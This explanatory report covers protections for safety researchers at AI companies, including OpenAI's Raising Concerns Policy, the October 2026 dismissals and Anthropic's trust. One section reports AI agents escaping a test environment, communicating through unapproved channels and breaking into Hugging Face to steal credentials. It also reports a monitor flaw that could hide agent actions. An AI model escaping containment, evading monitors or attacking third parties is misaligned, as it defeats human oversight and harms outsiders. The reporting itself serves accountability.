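# Written protections for safety researchers inside AI companies

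## Interference, retaliation and the rules meant to prevent them

Companies that build advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, employ researchers to find out whether those systems could cause serious harm. These researchers test models before release, look for ways people could misuse them, and study whether humans can still understand and control them. Some of this work leads to a safety finding, which is a result or observation suggesting that an AI system, or the way a company develops it, could cause serious harm. A safety finding can delay a product or embarrass the employer, so some companies and legislators have written rules to protect the researchers, as governments did earlier for their own scientists. It is unclear whether such rules change what people report.

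The people best placed to find a danger in an AI system work for the company that would lose money because of the finding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) traces the same problem through older industries. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged lungs, because their own workers fell ill. Exxon had accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s. Neither industry disclosed what it knew, and neither had a remedy that would have preserved its profits. When a remedy is cheap, closeness to the product helps safety because the company can learn of a fault early and repair it before launch, so the problem lies mostly with findings that are expensive to act on.

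### The stages of a safety finding

In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that a new model behaves well in tests but worse when nothing in its input suggests a test. Before the public can learn of this, the researcher has to choose the research question, get computing power and data, draft a report, pass the company's publication review, raise the matter internally and, if that fails, disclose it outside the company. A manager can interfere at any of these stages.

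The most detailed account of how this might happen comes from Meta, where six current and former employees alleged in September 2025 that the company had suppressed their research on child safety. They studied virtual-reality headsets and social media, not AI models. Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers* (2025) reports that Meta denies the allegations. SiliconANGLE's *Meta whistleblowers claim company buried information on child safety* (2025) reports the company's reply that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since early 2022. That figure does not show how many studies Meta refused or changed.

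The simplest way to interfere with research is to reject a study before it starts, so that there are no results to suppress. A US Senate (2025) letter to Meta's chief executive describes a "Social Issues Protocol", which imposed extra review on research into subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. According to whistleblowers, Meta turned down proposals to study teenagers' body image, and its legal staff cited regulatory concerns.

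If the project goes ahead, the researcher needs time on expensive chips that product teams also want. A refusal to provide it looks like ordinary budgeting, and often it is. Government science has the same ambiguity. In *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020) asked US federal scientists whether money and staff time had moved away from politically contentious work. Control over data can be more clearly targeted. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that early studies had found harm to headset users, and that Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he alleges that the company did not want the data because it was too risky to know.

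A company can interfere with a report once it has been drafted. Sattizahn says that Meta demanded reports describing the harm as industry-wide, although the data came from users of Meta's own headsets. Choices of method can also skew a report without any such order. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Meta study of benefits to well-being that used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1). Collaborations that looked for harm to the 2020 US election applied a stricter standard, adjusting their results for the number of comparisons they made. One of them found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The result had a p-value of 0.015 before the adjustment and a corresponding value of 0.076 after it, so it no longer counted as significant. Adjusting for many comparisons is good practice, and each choice is defensible alone. Readers can see the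 skew only by comparing the studies, and a ban on altering reports would not cover it.

Publication review is the company's approval process before staff may share research outside. Scientists in the technology industry generally need this approval and have also signed non-disclosure agreements. For this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider the suppression of internal research perhaps the hardest form of industry influence to detect. The public mostly learns of disputes over review when staff leave. In late 2025 four people told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's harm to the economy, and OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Reviewers can also weaken a warning just by delaying it, because companies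 replace their models within months and a warning about a replaced model loses much of its force.

A researcher who meets resistance can go to more senior people, a safety committee or a hotline. Managers can still limit who sees the findings. Sattizahn alleges that Meta restricted access to findings it considered too sensitive, so colleagues who could have used them never saw them. Many whistleblowers who first report internally later turn to outsiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of these people first told someone within the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had turned to an outsider.

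Even when a regulator, a journalist or an embedded evaluator (an outside safety assessor with staff-like access) is involved, an AI company can still control what information gets out. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, took part in an embedded evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 and said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. A company can also act against the researcher, usually for disputed reasons. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

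### Why a rule against one wrong does not supply the other

Interference means stopping, delaying, altering or burying research for commercial, political or managerial reasons rather than scientific ones. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. Both are hard to prove because they depend on motive. For example, an editor who cuts an overstated claim improves the research, but the same cut is interference if it is made to protect a launch date.

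A company can comply with a ban on retaliation and still suppress a finding. If the researcher keeps their job, salary and shares while the report stays unpublished, they have not suffered the kind of harm that would support a retaliation claim. A rule that guarantees a scientist's right to publish is just as incomplete, because it does little for someone who publishes and then loses their job in a reorganisation six months later.

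California's SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, and from adopting policies or contracts that prevent such reports. The policy archive AGORA reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law does not forbid a manager to delay or rewrite a study. Its nearest provision bans materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, but does not cover changes to internal drafts. If a researcher complains that a manager altered a report, this law protects the researcher only if the complaint also reveals one of the dangers or violations it lists.

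### Four kinds of codified protection

A codified protection is a written rule, in a company policy, contract or law, against interference or retaliation. It is enforceable if someone other than the manager accused of breaking it can apply it and provide a remedy.

Scientific integrity policies, which are an agency's written rules against altering, suppressing or delaying its scientists' work, are the protection that addresses interference most directly. Goldman and colleagues counted 28 US federal entities with such policies, whose provisions vary widely. Some give scientists the right to submit work to an outside journal, or to do a final review of official statements that cite their research. Each agency enforces its own policy, so the usual remedy is a correction or the release of a blocked paper, and getting it depends on officials who answer to the agency's leadership.

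A raising-concerns policy is a company's internal whistleblowing policy. It deals mainly with the person raising the concern, setting out who may report what, to whom, and with what protection. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* has separate tracks for misconduct and AI safety concerns, a ban on retaliation, and a section on reporting to outside bodies. OpenAI has also run an anonymous hotline since April 2024. The company itself investigates reports and decides on the remedy. AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that internal policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they explicitly grant them and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Limited independence is another weakness. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that in late 2025 OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the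 company in a dispute. Such a policy may work well against a rogue middle manager, but it is weakest when the complaint concerns the company's leadership.

A contract term binds both sides, and the worker or a union can take a breach to a court or an arbitrator. The remedy may be money, reinstatement or an order to comply, depending on the contract. Canadian government scientists have such protections in their union contracts. In the technology industry, contracts more often restrict workers. A non-disparagement clause, for example, forbids a worker to criticise the employer, sometimes for life. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign one to keep their vested equity.

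Statutes offer the broadest protection because an employer cannot override them with a contract or policy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty US federal statutes with whistleblower protections, besides the law that covers the government's own employees. These statutes protect only a "protected disclosure", a report that meets conditions on both its content and its recipient. The content condition is harder to meet for AI. Many of the statutes cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

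Employees largely enforce SB 53's ban on retaliation themselves, by suing. The employee must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the developer to stop the alleged retaliation while the case is pending, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. When considering a temporary order, the judge must weigh the chilling effect on other people, who may stay silent after seeing what happened, or might happen, to someone who spoke.

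### What complaint counts and surveys can measure

Comparing the number of complaints before and after a rule is adopted doesn't show whether the rule works, because the number depends on both how many people see a problem and what share of them report it. Suppose 100 people in one organisation see a problem and 20 report it, while in another 40 see a problem and 24 report it. The two organisations receive similar numbers of complaints, but the reporting rate, the share of people who saw a problem and told someone able to act on it, is 20% in the first and 60% in the second.

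Now suppose the first hypothetical organisation adopts a good rule. The number of people who see a problem falls by half, to 50, and the share who report it doubles, to 40%. The office still logs 20 complaints, so the count doesn't reflect either improvement.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and made awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. Neither number shows how many people saw a fraud and kept quiet. Beri and Baker's own sample can't show this either, because everyone in it spoke up, and they acknowledge that unreported cases seldom become public. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in their sample suffered retaliation, but these were famous cases, and a dismissal may have helped make them famous. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised,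 aggregate information on the reports that AI company employees make under SB 53, but this will also leave out how many employees could have reported.

A survey can supply the missing number because it also reaches people who saw something and stayed silent, but it records perceptions. Goldman and colleagues asked scientists how far they agreed that they could voice concerns "without fear of retaliation", and whether their agency adhered to its integrity policy. A scientist may suspect political motives behind a fair edit, or never learn that someone buried a report. People with a grievance may also be more likely to respond. Relying on perceptions is less of a problem for measuring retaliation than it seems, because fear keeps people silent whether or not it is well founded. It is more of a problem for measuring interference, because a scientist's belief that a manager had improper motives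 does not establish that the manager had them.

Most of the data comes from public agencies because outsiders can survey their staff. For their 2018 survey, Goldman and colleagues collected 63,248 email addresses at 16 US agencies, largely from public staff directories and freedom-of-information requests. AI companies don't have to publish staff lists, and as of late 2025 OpenAI had not committed to publishing statistics on its internal reports. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about the company's whistleblowing systems.

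Agencies and companies differ in at least two relevant ways. Career civil servants have tenure, which limits a manager's power to dismiss them, while staff at US technology companies typically work at will, meaning the employer can dismiss them at any time. AI companies also hold valuable trade secrets, and The Information reported that they have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose those secrets.

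## OpenAI from its exit agreements to the dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI published its raising-concerns policy in October 2024, five months after a scandal over the contracts it gave to departing staff. Vox reported that May that people who left had to sign a release within 60 days or risk losing vested equity, the part of their pay in company equity that they had already earned by staying. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, and those who signed could not disclose that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused to sign when he left that spring. He expected the refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

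Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, the company told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. It did so under pressure from the press, without an order from a court or regulator. The clause could do harm even though OpenAI never used it, because the threat of losing their savings can keep people quiet. Nobody knows how many people stayed quiet because of it, since they had also promised to keep the agreement secret.

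In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked the companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked them not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements, which is plausible, but readers still could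 not judge how serious the undisclosed problems were.

A month later, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators. Senators led by Brian Schatz then asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Senator Grassley (2024) cited press reports in which employees admitted that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety protocols to launch the GPT-4o model.

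Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, claims that the company punished him for going to its board. In his account, which the commentator thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about what he considered terrible cybersecurity and shared it with board members after a major security incident. OpenAI reprimanded him and later fired him for leaking. He says the company told him explicitly that it would not have fired him without the memo. He also says the supposed leak was a document on future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. No court has publicly ruled on the dispute.

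### The Raising Concerns Policy, clause by clause

OpenAI revised the policy on 12 January 2026. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can raise an "AI safety concern" about any risk that OpenAI's models or products pose to customers, third parties or society. The concern must rest on a reasonable belief, but they don't have to show that anyone broke a law. The policy's examples include gaps in testing before a launch, new dangers from more capable models, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for severe risks. Most safety findings would qualify easily. This breadth is the policy's main advantage over many whistleblower statutes.

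OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and product discussions. If that fails, or if they feel uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline the team manages. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous caller, though its staff can send follow-up questions through the line. This protects someone who reports a widely known problem better than someone who reports an experimental result, because describing the result can narrow the search to the few people who ran the experiment.

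The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It also protects people who take part in an investigation, refuse to join in misconduct or help a colleague make a report. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management" and does not protect anyone who knowingly makes a false report.

Staff can report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy names Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission, two federal employment agencies and the California Attorney General. Staff can use the Attorney General's hotline to report potentially catastrophic safety issues.

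OpenAI handles the two kinds of concern differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct complaint within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, and normally updates the complainant within 30 days. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The company may contact the complainant again 30 to 45 days after a retaliation case closes.

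A safety concern gets a looser review. Compliance consults subject experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. Compliance may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the researcher has no right to require escalation.

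**Outside safety organisations.** The main text of OpenAI's revised policy has no provision for reporting to private groups such as METR, although "Right to Warn" had asked for an independent organisation among the recipients. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, use of unapproved communication channels and mishandling of restricted data as examples of misconduct. In a summary published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that it still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason.

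The appendix for the European Union goes further, acknowledging that EU law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society organisations in limited circumstances, such as when the public faces imminent danger or an authority has failed to act in time. A researcher covered by EU law might therefore have legal protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks when disclosing information to a private safety group.

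### Complaints about interference with research

The policy does not expressly forbid managers to delay, rewrite or suppress research, although former staff had complained about pressure over publication before the 2026 revision. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He said there was a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most tasks).

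Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In December, Wired reported that he had described in a parting message a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. In an internal memo on the matter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself bringing AI into the world.

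Both complaints came from people who had already left OpenAI, and neither, as reported, identifies a paper that the company altered or blocked. They are stronger evidence of pressure than of interference. Even a well-documented complaint of this kind would fit the policy badly. Cunningham could have argued that economic harm is a risk to society and so a safety concern. But compliance could then have closed the complaint by finding that the right executives had made the publication decision, even if for commercial reasons.

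### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not approved, and around 700 then joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code.

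Two employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a congressional letter that cites the New York Times. In late October, OpenAI reported that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. This suggests the reported warning was well founded, although the two employees may not have foreseen this particular failure.

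If the account is right, a high reporting rate would not have prevented the breach. Two people reported a problem to someone able to act on it, and none of the coverage suggests that OpenAI punished them. The executives heard the warning and put the schedule first. A ban on retaliation does not prevent that, and the policy's review of safety concerns might have ended the same way, since the right decision-makers already had the information.

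After the breach, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine its records. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they had six days. Their technical contact, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. METR's detailed report came out in late August.

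The same two nonprofits ran a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August to test whether OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents could miss something. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on company devices but could see internal code and documents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

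OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary, from which the company had the right to redact sensitive information. METR noted that OpenAI made redactions, and the agreement barred the evaluators from independently disclosing what was removed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the redactions protected security details or hid embarrassing results.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

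Korbak and his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had been trying to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and people can read that text for signs of dangerous behaviour. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning.

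Balesni campaigned inside OpenAI for an industry agreement against such designs. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, he shared a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy. Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt too, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. They communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

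On 1 September The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, and the news broke on 1 October. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any with anyone outside the company.

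Korbak says OpenAI told him there had been a breach of trust because he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". In a post on X, reported in an NPR story carried by WNYC, he also wrote that the reason concerned how he communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Both men say that company leaders also cited the disappearing messages. OpenAI confirmed that it had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

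Wang's case is separate from the contacts with Greenblatt. She says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the violation was.

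Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for retreating from it. They also asked it to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, commit publicly to open discussion of safety, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

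OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to discuss individual cases. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

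Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. By the researchers' own count, 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development that Wang had helped inspire, so support for a slowdown cannot by itself explain her dismissal. thezvi records that, before the dismissals, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. But three of the people most involved in outside scrutiny of the company lost their jobs on the same day, and they say they still don't know exactly what they did wrong. Privacy is a fair reason to keep personnel matters from the public, but a poor reason to withhold a written explanation from the people concerned.

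### What the policy settled

On paper, the policy protected much of what the three had done. Balesni's campaign among his colleagues and Korbak's complaint about METR's access raised safety concerns internally, as OpenAI encourages employees to do. The policy also supports the company's case, because it treats unauthorised disclosures and the use of unapproved channels as misconduct. It is hard to say what counts as authorised when someone's job includes speaking to outsiders.

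No published rule specified which apps Korbak could use with METR, what he could discuss or who could approve an exception. A written rule of a page or two could have settled these questions beforehand. The researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI maintains that its rules on sensitive information were clear, and it may have internal documents that support this.

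The policy also lets no independent person decide whether a dismissal was retaliation. An employee can complain to Compliance, human resources, the legal department or the company's security investigators, but security investigators ran the inquiry that preceded these dismissals. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, yet everyone who could judge it works for the company. The policy provides no external appeal or right to written reasons, so it gave the three little recourse against a decision that senior leaders had publicly defended. The law may not help either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations.

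Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from someone in dispute with the company, and no survey exists to check it against. It is still credible, because employees who cannot tell which conversation led to a dismissal have reason to avoid all similar ones, whatever OpenAI's real motive was.

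### Congress and the new evaluators

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and urged it to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to their 11 sets of questions.

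By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a reply, and no lawsuit by the researchers had come to light. Casar had already complained in September that the company's answers about the Hugging Face breach were inadequate. Members of the minority party cannot compel a company to respond, but Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

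The closest thing to a new rule came in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements provide less than the ongoing, "employee-like" access for independent evaluators that Altman had publicly committed to in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

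Apollo obtained better terms on redaction than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that refusal.

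They do less for an employee who wants to pass on a concern. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The assessors also lack access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replies that they can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. For now, a worried researcher cannot use this route confidentially, which is a serious limitation so soon after the dismissals.

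### The foundation and the board's safety committee

OpenAI's unusual ownership ought to help in such cases. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, which runs the business. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. Safety findings can therefore be taken to someone other than the managers responsible for the launch.

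However, the committee's known powers cover models and safety practices, not the employment of the people who study them. Under the Raising Concerns Policy, Compliance also decides whether a concern reaches the committee. Personal contact with directors has not given employees much protection either. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him for sending his memo to the board, although that was before the restructuring. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member weeks before he lost his job. The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, but the published reply came from the company's research leaders. The committee may have reviewed the dismissals privately, but employees deciding whether to speak up have no public sign that it did.

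A court may now examine how this structure worked before the breach. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the Group over the Hugging Face attack, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet tested the allegations. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents, they could show whether the two employees' warnings about monitoring ever reached the safety committee.

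## Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also given people with no financial stake in the company power over its board. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start it. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated mission is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

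The founders thought this legal form was not enough because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out, it makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore set up a trust with five seats for people with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees hold a special share, Class T, which pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

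### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It remains a public benefit corporation, and the trust keeps its power over the board majority. The founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those matters include the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors share the other 49.9%.

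An investor who wanted Anthropic to suppress a safety finding to protect the share price could not outvote the founders or replace the board. Anthropic also warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But a listing still creates pressure because many employees own shares, including the managers who decide what researchers may publish, and they can now see every day how much bad news reduces the value of those shares.

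The trust is also less secure than its power over the board suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A similar doubt applies to the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither made a career in AI research.

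Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She also chairs the board, and her brother Dario Amodei is the chief executive.

### What the trustees could do about a blocked finding

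Suppose an Anthropic researcher finds a serious fault in a model and an executive refuses to release the result. The trustees have no stated power to order its release, reinstate the researcher or award compensation. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They can advise the board and the company's leaders, which might be enough if the executive had acted alone. If advice failed, they could replace directors, and the new directors could overrule or remove the executive.

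The power to replace directors could be a strong remedy if the whole leadership had abandoned the company's mission, but trustees are unlikely to use it over one paper. They would also have to learn of the dispute first, and their published powers concern board seats rather than complaints from staff. The trust may still help without acting, because executives know that most directors were chosen by people who gain nothing from a launch. This effect is a guess, since no case is publicly known in which the trustees intervened over a researcher's finding.

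Delaware law also lets stockholders sue directors for failing to weigh the company's public purpose. In a listed company, they need to own only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Some Anthropic researchers probably own that much. However, the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve the decision, so a researcher who sued over a blocked paper would rarely win.

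### Reporting a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's written protections for staff grew out of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to a process for staff to report breaches anonymously to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. By 18 December 2025, Anthropic had published the details in its *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*.

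AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed the policy's publication as the first by an AI company that did not follow a scandal or pressure from regulators. That is a little generous, since California's SB 53 took effect two weeks later and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, though not to publish the policy behind it. Anthropic had openly supported that law. It had been less comfortable with an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and, according to Transformer, criticised that bill's whistleblower protections in its letter of support.

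Anthropic's reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says other internal policies, which it had not published by December 2025, cover lawbreaking and other misconduct. Employees and board members can use the reporting channel. AIWI interprets the policy as also allowing research partners and evaluation organisations to use it, but found it unclear whether contractors can. OpenAI's policy, as written, is much broader because it accepts concerns about any risk to society.

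The narrow scope matters most when a researcher complains about interference. If a manager left a dangerous result out of a risk report required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, the researcher could argue that this breached the policy. The researcher would struggle to argue the same about a manager who blocked a paper on emotional dependence on chatbots, because the policy is about catastrophic risks.

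Anthropic also writes the rules whose breach staff may report, and it revises them often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 2026. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from the company's own roadmap and risk reports. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is ignoring one of these recommendations may have a serious concern but no breach to report.

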